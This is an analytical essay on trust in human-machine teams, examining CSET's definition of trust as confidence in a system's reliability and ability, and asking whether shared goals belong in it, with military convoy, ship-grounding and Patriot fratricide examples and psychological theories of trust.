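# Trust in human-machine teams: confidence in a system's reliability, and the place of shared goals

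## Human-machine teams and the basic vocabulary of trust

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one machine that depend on each other's work to reach a common outcome. Armies want such teams for surveillance and supply, hospitals for diagnosis and surgery, and factories for manufacturing. Most people who write about these teams think they work only if the human members trust the machine, and by trust they usually mean a form of confidence. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes trust as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks and goals. This description doesn't specify whose goals they are. Few people would leave that unspecified for a human colleague. A surgeon wants an assistant who is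 competent and who is also trying to save the same patient. It is hard to say whether anything similar holds for a machine, partly because of the vocabulary.

### Teams, tools and automation

Someone using a drill directs its every movement, whereas someone supervising automation, such as an airline pilot with the autopilot on, hands over a stretch of work and then watches. Konaev and colleagues describe this supervisory role in the military: people set and monitor tasks and goals, make safety-critical decisions and authorise lethal force. In a team, the person and the machine depend on each other. Each needs information about what the other is about to do, and each adjusts to the other as the work goes on.

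In *Future Directions in Human Machine Teaming Workshop*, Laird, Ranganath and Gershman report on a July 2019 meeting of 21 researchers that the US Department of Defense sponsored. They illustrate teamwork with a person and a machine preparing a meal. The two agree on the menu, divide the dishes, warn each other when they will need a particular pot, and empty the large one together. To do this, each has to keep track of its own intentions, the other's intentions and their shared plan. A machine that tracked only its own intentions could still chop onions, but a person would have to supervise it. Workshop participants had the same complaint about existing systems, which demanded a user's undivided attention.

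Definitions of teaming usually mention a goal. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the field, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) distinguish several related terms. Human-machine interaction is communication through an interface, with little collaboration. Human-machine teaming is a partnership in pursuit of a shared objective. Human-autonomy teaming adds distinct roles and a highly autonomous machine. They rate the machine's autonomy in ordinary human-machine teaming as only low to medium, so it is evidently the shared objective, not independence, that makes a machine a teammate. This definition takes for granted that a machine can have an objective to share. Defining teaming by a "common outcome" requires less, since the arrival of a column of trucks is an outcome common to the drivers and the trucks, whether or not the trucks have goals.

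Few systems in 2021 qualified as teammates by any of these standards. Konaev and colleagues called them "still largely tools and not true teammates", and the 2019 workshop had reached the same conclusion. It cited Apple's voice assistant Siri, which was asked to play a good song and searched for a song with that title. Any current assistant can handle such a request, so that conclusion is out of date for conversation. It is much less out of date for military ground vehicles, from which CSET draws one of its examples.

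### The convoy

In that example, soldiers drive the lead truck of a supply convoy and unmanned trucks follow it. The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes a convoy of one lead truck and four followers. The arrangement is attractive because fewer soldiers ride in trucks where they could be killed. According to RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020), a summary of the policy institute's study for the Army, it would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. The researchers compared it with two alternatives. Keeping a soldier in the driver's seat of every follower to monitor the automation and take over would put 28 percent fewer at risk than current practice, and removing all soldiers from the convoy would put 78 percent fewer at risk.

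The 37 percent figure refers to people exposed to danger, not expected casualties. The gain over the more cautious version is nine percentage points, which the Army would achieve by taking the last person out of each follower's cab. RAND was wary of doing this because if one truck halts at an obstacle that its software cannot handle, and nobody is aboard to drive around it, the whole convoy becomes vulnerable. The study therefore recommended keeping a soldier in each follower as a first step.

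The Army was more optimistic, and claimed that the trucks had shown they could drive on any surface and in any conditions as if each had a full crew. In September 2020 it began a yearlong trial with a transportation company of 60 trucks at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023) reported that the Army then wound the programme down, arranged to convert the trucks back to ordinary ones and sought commercial technology. The article presents this as a change of procurement route, so it does not establish whether the trucks could drive as well as the Army claimed.

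The Army has since chosen a supplier. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* gives the middle of fiscal year 2027 as the target for giving a unit prototypes. Self-driving trucks have existed for more than twenty years, but New Atlas' *US Army backs stealthy robotic trucks to transform military logistics* notes that they have mostly been used in convoys overseen by small human crews. The Army is moving slowly even on American bases. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, describes a November 2026 trial of commercial cars and vans in which people drive the vehicles for the first few weeks to map approved routes. El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases* adds that a safety driver will then ride in each vehicle before any driverless operation. A combat convoy like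 the one in the example, with one crewed truck and several uncrewed ones, is still only planned.

A soldier in the lead truck has to be confident that the followers will hold the route and their spacing on bad roads, among animals and across open country. Konaev and colleagues single out the need to know what a follower will do when it meets an obstacle. Stopping, steering round it and waiting for orders may each be sensible, but the crew ahead has to plan for one of them. The soldier also needs some assurance that nobody has tampered with the software, since RAND lists cyberattack among the main risks in developing such trucks. All of this concerns what the trucks can do. While everything goes well, it is easy to overlook what the designers have set the trucks to prioritize when the cargo, the timetable and the crew's safety conflict, but the soldier has to be confident of that too.

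### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and reliability

The soldier is the trustor (the one who trusts), and the follower truck is the trustee (the one trusted). Four words describe their relationship, and people use them almost interchangeably in ordinary speech.

| Word | What it describes | In the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A state of the trustor | The soldier expects the followers to keep up and to handle obstacles safely |
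| Trustworthiness | A property of the trustee | The trucks' sensors, software and priorities would justify that expectation, whether or not anyone has it |
| Reliance | The trustor's behaviour | The soldier drives on without stopping to check |
| Reliability | The trustee's performance record | The trucks have consistently done what their specification requires, under stated conditions |

In *Trust in automation*, a widely used review of research on how people depend on machines, Lee and See stress above all the distinction between trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour that also depends on other things. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect reliance. People can rely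 on machines they don't trust, too. A soldier ordered to drive the lead truck relies on the automated trucks that follow, and may still think they are dangerous. So a researcher who measures trust by counting how often people use a machine is also measuring the other things that affect use.

Reliability and trustworthiness differ less sharply. Lee and See treat reliability as one aspect of a system's performance, along with its predictability and ability, and a good record is among the best reasons for trusting anything. But the value of a record depends on where the system was tested. RAND observed that most tests of automated driving had taken place where roads were well kept and had standard markings and signs. A thousand faultless miles there give a soldier good reason to trust an automated truck on similar roads, but little reason to trust it on a dirt track under fire.

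The table shows why trust is, as a 2017 report by the Center for Naval Analyses put it, "not an innate trait of the system." A manufacturer can build a truck that deserves trust, but whether a soldier trusts it also depends on the soldier, and on training, rank, past breakdowns and what the last unit said about it. Engineers sometimes speak as though trust were a component. Konaev and colleagues found that defence research concentrates on ways to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and robustness, and they contrast this focus with the 2017 report's remark.

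### Calibration, misuse and disuse

A person's trust in a machine may not match the machine's trustworthiness. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds the system's capability, leads to misuse, in which people rely on the machine in circumstances where its working assumptions no longer hold. Distrust, or trust that falls short of the system's capability, leads to disuse, in which people reject a machine that would have helped them. Lee and See give the example of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits to the mills.

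Trust can match a system's capability on average and still be poorly matched in particular situations. If a soldier trusts the truck about as much on a flooded track as on a dry highway, that trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Trust can also lack specificity. The soldier may judge the truck as a whole when only its obstacle detection is weak, or may not yet have adjusted to a change in its capability an hour ago.

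The last of these helped cause the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* on 10 June 1995. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Lee and See, who use the case as an example of misplaced trust, write that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. But the NTSB says the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, roughly the time between the noon departure on 9 June and the grounding.

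About 52 minutes out of port, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from speed and heading alone, and showed a short code on its display to indicate this. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship gradually drifted west. The officers' safeguards were less independent than they looked. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position, but both were now calculated from the same speed and compass data, so they matched. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. A separate radio navigation system had the correct position when the ship ran aground, and regularly checking the GPS against it would have exposed the error.

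Other signs were visible through the window. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and did not check it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. He later explained that the displays had indicated to him that he did not need to check. The officer who relieved him never found the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it. He also took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then discoloured water ahead.

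The first cause the NTSB named was the officers' "overreliance" on the automated features of the bridge. This behaviour is well documented, but identifying the attitude behind it takes some inference. The chief officer's explanation sounds like trust. The second officer may have trusted the display so completely that he thought the buoy must be there, or he may have been hiding a lapse, and the bridge instruments could not record which. The agency also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act, so overtrust is only a partial explanation. Still, it fits Lee and See's account closely. The officers knew of one GPS fault, which made the radar map jump about and set off the alarm. Their trust suited a receiver that gave such obvious signs of failure, but on this voyage it failed silently.

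Other pilots showed the same weakness in a simulator experiment that Konaev and colleagues describe. The 25 pilots received an automated warning of an engine fire while every other engine reading was normal, and all of them shut the engine down. They also missed 55 percent of the automation failures that came without an alert, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to detect such failures.

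These cases do not depend on whose goals the machine served. The autopilot and the officers were both steering for Boston, but the autopilot had the wrong position. Lee and See's account of calibration suits this kind of problem because their diagram plots a person's trust against a single quantity, "automation capability", with "trustworthiness" in brackets beneath it as a synonym. If trustworthiness also includes the goals a machine is set to pursue, trust can match capability exactly and still be misplaced.

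### What a definition decides

How researchers define trust affects what they measure. Konaev and colleagues list questionnaires, records of whether people follow a system's advice, and recordings of brain activity, all of which are treated as measurements of trust. A researcher who defines trust as an attitude will give the convoy's soldiers a questionnaire, while one who defines it as behaviour will count how often they stop to check on the followers. The two methods may well give different results for the same crew.

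How trust is defined also affects what engineers build. If trust is confidence in performance, they should improve the sensors and, as Konaev and colleagues suggest, let the soldier ask the truck in advance what it would do at an obstacle and get an answer in plain language. If trust also concerns the truck's priorities, the soldier also needs to know what those priorities are, which better sensors will not reveal.

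The choice of definition also determines what counts as a failure. Suppose a follower truck meets a fallen tree during an ambush, halts as its specification requires, and leaves the convoy stuck on the road. The truck has performed correctly under a definition based only on whether the system accomplishes its defined tasks, but it has failed under one that refers to the goals of the soldiers in front, who wanted above all to escape.

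## The definition: confidence in a system's conclusions and its ability to accomplish goals

The CSET definition has three slightly different wordings. Konaev and colleagues use one in the summary and introduction of *Trusted Partners* and another in the chapter on trust. A companion article from CSET has the third.

| Where it appears | Whose confidence | In the reliability of | And in the ability to |
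|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and introduction | "the human's" | "the system's conclusions" | "accomplish defined tasks and goals" |
| Chapter on trust | "the human's" | "the system's conclusions" | "perform specified tasks and accomplish defined goals" |
| Companion article | "an individual's" | "the technology's conclusions" | "accomplish defined goals" |

The goals are "defined" in all three versions and "shared" in none.

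The versions also differ in how much they claim. In the chapter, Konaev and colleagues adopt the definition "for the purposes of this report". A definition stipulated this way can't be false, though it may not be useful. In the summary, they write that trust is a complex concept and that this is what it refers to "in essence", which is a claim about what trust is and could be wrong. CSET reprints the summary's version on its web page for the report.

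### Why CSET wanted a definition

CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, published in October 2020, examines the fiscal 2020 research budgets of the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Only 18 of the 789 research components related to autonomy, or about 2 percent, mentioned the word "trust", as did 11 of the 287 related to AI, or about 4 percent.

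CSET staff thought trust mattered because people don't use machines they distrust. Their 2020 Defense One article, *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?*, warned that operators who distrusted a decision aid would be reluctant to follow its recommendations, and the military would then lose the speed and precision it wanted from the aid. The article uses the word "trust" throughout without defining it. *Trusted Partners* gave the definition four months later.

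Counting uses of the word "trust" is a crude way to find research on it. Konaev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the other budget descriptions mentioned robustness, explainability, assurance and similar qualities, and that classified programmes may also study trust. But they argue that these qualities are not synonyms for trust. Their definition supports this, because it treats trust as a person's confidence in a system, whereas robustness is a property of the system itself.

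The counts are also old, and the 2020 percentages may no longer hold. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* (2025) reports that the Air Force wanted $789 million (the match with the earlier number is a coincidence) for a single programme of drones that fly alongside fighter jets. The gap wasn't limited to the United States. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) described trust in such systems among the armed forces as "significantly under-researched".

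### Whose confidence, and in what

More than one person usually has to trust a military system, although "the human" and "an individual" both suggest one person beside one machine, which fits the soldier in the lead truck. In Modern War Institute's *Trust the AI but Keep Your Powder Dry*, Tom Gaines and Amanda Mercier of the US Army's 1st Special Forces Command include among those who need to trust it the team's leaders, adjacent units and the people who integrate the team into a larger organisation. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) adds allies, who need confidence in each other's developments, and the public, who place their trust in the armed forces rather than in any particular machine.

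The gravest accident that Konaev and colleagues discuss has more than one possible trustor. On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a mission over Baghdad when the Patriot missile defence system classified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers fired a missile, which destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot seconds later. Investigators partly blamed the operators' uncritical trust in automation. Konaev and colleagues also point to the crews' training and to an Army air defence culture that encouraged overtrust. One can apply the CSET definition to the director, the crews and perhaps the Army, but the answer may differ for each. The pilot, who depended on the system more than any of them, may never have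 thought about it.

The accident also shows why the definition has two parts. The Patriot reached a false conclusion even though it was fully able to hit a target. Konaev and colleagues give another reason, which is that they wanted a single definition to cover robots that act in the physical world, virtual agents such as assistants, and embedded software that the user never sees. If trust were only confidence in a machine's actions, an officer who followed an algorithm's recommended supply route would not be trusting the algorithm, because it only recommends the route and doesn't drive it. Including "conclusions" extends the definition to advice, classifications and forecasts.

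Reliability has to mean more than consistency here, since a system that labelled every F/A-18 a ballistic missile would be consistent. The operator needs classifications that are usually true in the conditions at hand. Recommendations are better judged by whether they serve the user's goals than by whether they are true. An officer choosing a route might want speed, low fuel use or safety, and the software may have ranked the routes by something else. So the question of whose goals count already arises in the first half of the definition, which mentions only the system's conclusions.

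"Ability" covers what a system can do, not whether it will do it. A truck may be able to wait for a stranded crew but have settings that make it drive on. The chapter version also distinguishes tasks from goals, while the companion article mentions only goals. The distinction is worth keeping because a follower truck can perform every specified task, holding its spacing and braking for obstacles, and still deliver its cargo to a depot that the enemy captured an hour earlier.

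### What "defined" leaves open

A defined goal is one that somebody has stated in advance. It may be the goal of the Army, the manufacturer, the soldier or all three, so a defined goal can be shared but doesn't have to be.

A good reason to prefer the neutral word is that engineers can test whether a truck reaches a depot by dawn, but not whether it achieves a goal that nobody has written down. Konaev and colleagues doubt that operators would trust a system whose developers had not specified and tested the relevant features. They don't specify whose goals the system should achieve, and neither does one trust scale in the HRI Scale Database (2024), a collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction. That scale bases trust on information about the trustee's ability "to achieve specific goals".

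Knowing a machine's goal is not enough to predict how it will pursue that goal. Konaev and colleagues describe a series of Defense Department studies in which a simulated robotic mule accompanied a squad of soldiers. The robot displayed its current goal, such as returning to base, its current priority, such as saving time, and the extra fuel that this priority would use. Participants understood the robot best when it displayed its intent, its logic and the likely outcome. Two mules with the same goal could take very different routes home if one was set to save time and the other to save fuel. The CSET definition mentions goals but not priorities, unless one counts a priority as a further goal. Gaines and Mercier discuss priorities separately. They treat "What are your priorities?" as the closest one can come to asking whether a machine cares, but insist that machines care about nothing and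 that their priorities come from programming.

In their slides for *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, the philosopher David Danks and Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, discuss systems that construct plans extending beyond a "local" goal. Such a system will have intermediate goals that nobody defined. If a truck's planner picks a route to the depot through a crowded village, a soldier can be confident that the truck will arrive without trusting it to choose the route.

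### What the definition left behind

Konaev and colleagues don't say how they arrived at their wording, but in endnote 14 they note that trust has many definitions and list several. The closest to theirs comes from Freedy, DeVisser and colleagues (2007), in *Measurement of trust in human-robot collaboration*. As Konaev and colleagues quote it, trust in automation is "trust in the capability of a system to accomplish an individual's goals". This is circular because it uses "trust" to define trust. The CSET version replaces "trust" with "confidence", "capability" with "ability", and "an individual's goals" with "defined goals". The strong similarity suggests that Konaev and colleagues adapted this definition directly, though it doesn't prove that they did.

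The endnote also quotes Lee and See, who define trust as an attitude about an agent's help with an individual's goals under "uncertainty and vulnerability". It mentions the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who based trust on ability, benevolence and integrity, and a later proposal to add predictability or reliability. The CSET definition includes ability and reliability but leaves out benevolence, integrity, uncertainty, vulnerability and the individual who holds the goals.

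Losing the individual from the definition perhaps mattered very little in the laboratory. *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (Freedy, De Visser and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments by the same four researchers. Twelve people aged 18 to 25 each commanded a simulated unmanned ground vehicle that had to clear a route by killing six attackers. The vehicle aimed and fired by itself, with low, medium or high competence, and each participant completed five missions at each level. Participants could take over from the vehicle, but had instructions to do so only when they thought this would shorten the mission. The experimenters had defined the individual's goal, so it could not differ from the goal the vehicle was set to pursue.

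The trust ratings are harder to fit to either definition. Trust in the least competent vehicle rose from 58 to 78 over the five missions, while trust in the other two stayed at about 85 and 90. Freedy and colleagues concluded that people who know a robot will make mistakes come to trust it "to make those mistakes". If they are right, trust can be confidence that a system will fail in a familiar way, which is nearly the opposite of confidence in its ability to accomplish a goal.

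But their own data give reasons to doubt this. Partway through the missions, they tested how well participants could predict the vehicle's behaviour. Scores were around 85 percent for the medium and high levels but only about 60 percent for the low one, so the vehicle that participants supposedly came to trust because they knew its faults was the hardest to predict. (The scores cover all five missions together, so prediction may have improved later on.) A simpler explanation is that participants saw the vehicle hit more often, because it shot better at close range and they apparently learned to drive it closer to the enemy. Under the CSET definition, trust should then rise, although the team had improved rather than the vehicle itself.

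Freedy and colleagues also tried to measure trust without asking anyone about it. They divided the loss to be expected from leaving the robot in control by the number of times the operator took over:

REL = (P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … + PₙCₙ) / K

P and C are evidently the probability and the cost of a failure on each of n trials, and K is the number of interventions. A high score means that the operator let a risky robot carry on, which they call overtrust. A low score means that the operator intervened often when the expected loss was small, which is undertrust. They tried the measure on one participant and ran no statistical tests. An operator who never intervenes has no score, because K is zero, although this is the clearest case of overtrust. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a cost. The experimenters could do that in the simulation, but in a real convoy the Army might count lost cargo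 and the crew might count lost lives.

The CSET definition also leaves out vulnerability. Suppose a retired engineer reads the test reports at home and becomes exactly as confident in the trucks as the soldier who has to lead them through hostile country. Their trust is equal under the CSET definition, but Lee and See would see a difference, since only the soldier has anything to lose. Konaev and colleagues describe the military environment as adversarial, uncertain and lethal, but they treat this danger as a reason why trust matters, not as part of what trust is.

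The definition doesn't specify whose goal the system must accomplish. An ambush party that has watched the convoy for weeks may be entirely confident that the follower trucks will recognise a felled tree and stop. That is confidence in the trucks' conclusions and in their ability to perform a specified task. The definition excludes it only through the opening phrase "in the context of human-machine teaming", because the ambushers aren't on the team.

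### Where the word "shared" appears

Much therefore depends on what makes a team, and several later writers use the word "shared" in defining one. Chen and colleagues refer to a shared objective, and *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* defines a human-AI team as at least one human and one AI agent "working towards some shared goal". Neither phrase is part of a definition of trust.

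Other recent work applies "shared" to something other than goals, or discusses goals without using the word. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on commanding soldier-machine partnerships, says effective collaboration needs shared mental models, meaning that team members have a similar understanding of each other's roles, capabilities and intentions. But a team member can understand an intention without having it. On trust between people and AI, the paper stresses the system's transparency and reliability. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) objects to strict definitions that confine the study of trust to what affects reliance or compliance, and to the lack of research on how goals are "adapted, negotiated, or aligned". It calls for that research but doesn't propose a new definition of trust.

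Konaev and colleagues describe human-machine teaming as "most basically, a relationship", which could hold between parties with quite different aims, so the word "teaming" doesn't supply the "shared" that the CSET definition leaves out. Even if sharing a goal were a condition of being on the team, the soldier would have to find out whether the trucks met it before the definition could apply to her. She would first need confidence about their goals, which the definition doesn't mention.

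A later sentence in *Trusted Partners*, about how trust develops, includes two of the things missing from the definition: the relation between the parties' goals and the trustor's exposure to harm. Konaev and colleagues write that trust, whether between people or between people and machines, grows out of repeated interactions. These reveal values, preferences and beliefs, which "help develop shared goals and expectations" and let people evaluate risk.

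The passage draws on Roff and Danks's *Trust but Verify* (2018), which identifies one type of trust that depends only on judging the trustee predictable or reliable, and that suits any artifact. The CSET definition is close to this type, but Roff and Danks's worry about weapons that learn goes beyond it. A weapon that adapts to its surroundings may change in ways its users neither expect nor understand, so what a soldier learned about it last month may no longer be true. Konaev and colleagues quote them as saying that the battlespace is "a dangerous place to be figuring out the preferences and values" of such a weapon. This worry would be odd if soldiers needed only confidence in the weapon's performance, though one could still treat its preferences simply as evidence of how it will perform.

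The definition and the passage can both be right if shared goals cause trust but aren't part of it, just as practising together makes an orchestra better but isn't part of the definition of good playing. On this reading, a soldier could come to have the same trust in a machine for another reason, such as a long record of tests. Whether it would really be the same trust depends on the argument for shared goals, which Konaev and colleagues don't give.

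### Two cases in the convoy

The CSET definition works well when something is wrong with the trucks. Suppose a follower keeps halting on a clear road and the crew ahead begins to lose confidence in it. The software may be mistaking shadows for ditches, so that its conclusions are wrong but its ability to stop is fine. Or the software may be interpreting the road correctly while the truck lacks the power to climb the hill. The crew and the engineers should respond differently to each fault. Faults of the first kind do occur. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, investigators learned that the system had recognised pedestrians accurately in simulations but was poor at classifying people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by walking alongside a bicycle. A soldier who had heard only about the simulations would have trusted the system too much, and the definition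 identifies her mistake as overconfidence in its conclusions.

Now suppose that the trucks work as the Army specified. A mine disables the lead truck and injures its crew. The following trucks identify the wreck as an obstacle, steer round it and carry their ammunition to a besieged outpost. The crew knew the trucks would do this, because before leaving they had asked the system what it would do in this situation and received a clear answer. Did the crew trust the trucks?

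The crew were confident, with good reason, that the system would make the delivery, but they rightly had no confidence that it would get them home. Whether they trusted it depends on which goal is used, and the CSET definition doesn't specify one. Restoring the phrase "an individual's goals" would at least direct attention to the people in the wrecked truck, but it wouldn't settle the matter. Those people may have volunteered for the run, and they may want the ammunition to get through and also want not to be left on the road.

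## Trust in psychology: attitude, willingness and expectation

Whether the crew of the wrecked truck trusted the system depends partly on what kind of mental state trust is, and psychologists have long disagreed about that. Some define trust as an expectation about what another person will do, others as a willingness to be exposed to harm, and Lee and See define it as an attitude. The choice determines whether "confidence", the word in the CSET definition, means the same thing as trust or is only one of its causes.

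### Expectation and willingness

In 1967 the American psychologist Julian Rotter defined interpersonal trust as an "expectancy" that another's word, promise or statement "can be relied upon". He repeated the definition in *Interpersonal trust, trustworthiness, and gullibility* (1980) and called the expectancy "generalized". The definition suits a talking machine quite well, because a soldier who asks a follower truck what it would do at an obstacle, and gets an answer in plain language, can expect the truck to behave as it described.

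Rotter's questionnaire, however, has no items about any particular trustee. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, object that it measures something like a personality trait, with items such as "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises." Lee and See cite research in which people who trust readily were no more gullible than others. In one experiment with automation, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about machines detected 53.4 percent of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs more study.

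In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber described two expectations. As Lee and See quote him, people expect "technically competent role performance", and they expect those with a moral duty towards them to show "special concern for other's interests above their own". A patient hopes for both from a surgeon. The CSET definition nearly restates the expectation of competence but contains nothing like special concern.

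Mayer and colleagues define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other party to do something important to her, and accepts this vulnerability whether or not she can monitor or control what the other does. In their view, expecting something of people is not enough to count as trusting them. They give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His employees can predict him perfectly, and for that reason they tell him nothing. A truck that always left a stranded crew behind would be just as predictable, but few soldiers would want to rely on it.

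The definition covers only trustees whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. A follower truck falls somewhere between the weather and a colleague. Because the definition depends on the trustor's perception, a soldier who thinks the truck decides to stop could trust it, but one who thinks of it as a brake wired to a sensor could not, even if both led the same convoy.

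### Attitude, and the chain from belief to behaviour

Lee and See drop this restriction. They define trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" even though the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine, but it must act "on behalf of the person" who trusts it. By this definition, the ambushers who are confident that the trucks will stop at a felled tree do not trust the trucks, because the trucks are not acting for them.

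Lee and See use a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein to sort out the competing definitions. People form beliefs from information and experience, then evaluate those beliefs, partly by feeling, to arrive at an attitude. The attitude leads them to form an intention, which they act on if circumstances allow. A soldier may believe, from reports and her own runs, that the followers stop for nearly every obstacle. She feels comfortable leading them, so she intends to drive the whole route without halting to check on them, and does so unless a burst tyre forces her to stop.

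Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, which comes between beliefs about the machine and the intention to rely on it. They therefore distinguish trust from reliance. If trust were the act of relying, the burst tyre would count as a loss of trust. They have a similar worry about treating trust as an intention, as Mayer and colleagues in effect do, because things other than trust can influence intentions too.

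Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from action. In their model, a person weighs trust in the trustee against the perceived risk of the situation and acts only if the trust is greater. An employee may also cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

### Where confidence falls on the chain

Konaev and colleagues don't say where their "confidence" belongs in this sequence. It could be a belief or an attitude, but it isn't a behaviour or an intention, since someone can be confident in a truck without intending to use it.

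Suppose two soldiers both think the truck behind them will stop 99 times in 100, but one drives calmly and the other keeps looking in the mirror. If confidence is an estimate of probability, they are equally confident, and Lee and See would say they share a belief but differ in trust. In ordinary speech, though, people would say the soldier watching the mirror lacks confidence, which makes confidence sound like an attitude.

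Psychologists defined trust as confidence long before CSET did. Kim et al., writing about romantic relationships, quote Morton Deutsch's 1973 definition of trust as "confidence" that one will find "what is desired" from another person "rather than what is feared". Mayer and colleagues quote Deutsch's earlier statement, from 1960, that a trusting person must have confidence in the other's "ability and intention" to produce a good result. The CSET definition includes ability but not intention.

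Rempel, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, a look back at some forty years of work on couples, takes an even broader view of trust. He thinks anything that measures "the level of confidence in an expected future outcome" measures trust. He also accepts that this confidence may be a calculation or a gut feeling, and that the two can conflict in the same person. But he excludes confidence that someone will do harm, which he calls distrust.

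The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust from confidence, and Mayer and colleagues follow him. People who leave the house each morning without a weapon are confident, in his sense, because they never consider the alternative. They trust only when they recognise that they could be disappointed and choose to go ahead anyway. If it never occurred to the officers of the *Royal Majesty* that their GPS position could be wrong, then on this view they were confident in it but did not trust it.

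The CSET definition is easiest to read as describing a belief, because the confidence is about two facts, how reliable the system's conclusions are and what the system can do. Lee and See would count such beliefs among the things trust is based on. "Confidence" can also be read as an attitude, but anyone who reads it that way would have to explain what the attitude adds to the beliefs.

### What people base their trust on

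Mayer and colleagues identify three characteristics that make a trustee seem trustworthy: ability, integrity and benevolence. They give the example of an employee considering a mentor. The mentor has ability if she knows the profession and the company's politics, integrity if she keeps to principles the employee finds acceptable, and benevolence if she wants to do this particular employee good for reasons other than her own profit. A manager with high ability and integrity but less benevolence might learn of the employee's mistake and use it in whatever way helps the company most, even at the employee's expense. This manager resembles the trucks that steered round the wreck and delivered the ammunition.

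For automation, Lee and See replace these with performance (what a machine does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why it was built).

| Question about the trustee | A person, in Mayer and colleagues | Automation, in Lee and See | In the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Ability: skill within some domain | Performance: its record, including reliability, predictability and ability | The followers have kept up on bad roads |
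| How does it do it? | Integrity: keeping to principles the trustor accepts | Process: algorithms that suit the situation | The route planner's method works on a damaged road |
| Why does it do it? | Benevolence: wanting to do the trustor good | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended | The designers built the trucks to deliver cargo with fewer soldiers at risk |

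Both qualities in the CSET definition, reliability and ability, fall under performance.

The two schemes match less closely than they appear to in the table. Both papers try to fit earlier research into their own scheme, and they sometimes put the same idea in different places. Mayer and colleagues treat a coworker's reliability as a sign of integrity, whereas Lee and See assign reliability to performance. This makes some sense, because reliability means keeping promises in a coworker but continuing to run in a truck. Mayer and colleagues also class agreement in values with integrity, while Lee and See put it under purpose.

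Lee and See also reword benevolence as the extent to which the trustee's motives are "aligned with those of the trustor", which is not the same as wanting to do the trustor good. A hired guard who is paid on delivery wants the convoy to arrive as much as the crew do, but may not care about them. A doctor who forbids a patient to smoke cares about him but opposes what he wants. Alignment is easier to apply to a machine, since engineers can program a truck to pursue its crew's goals without giving it feelings about them.

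Of Lee and See's three bases of trust, only purpose brings in the trustee's own goals, in the form of the goals its designers had. Performance and process also mention goals, but they concern whether the automation can achieve the operator's. Lee and See write that operators who know what the designers intended will tend to trust the automation to achieve "the goals it was designed to achieve". Purpose in this sense is weaker than benevolence, because the designers may have meant to benefit someone other than the operator. A soldier could know why the Army bought the trucks and see that it was using them as intended, but also know that the plan did not include rescuing her.

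People can sometimes infer a machine's purpose without being told it. Lee and See describe operators who watch what a machine does, infer how it works, and infer from that what its designers wanted. A good record can therefore be evidence about goals as well as competence, but only if the goals have had a chance to conflict. If the lead truck never broke down in a year of runs, the crew would have no evidence of what the followers do when it does.

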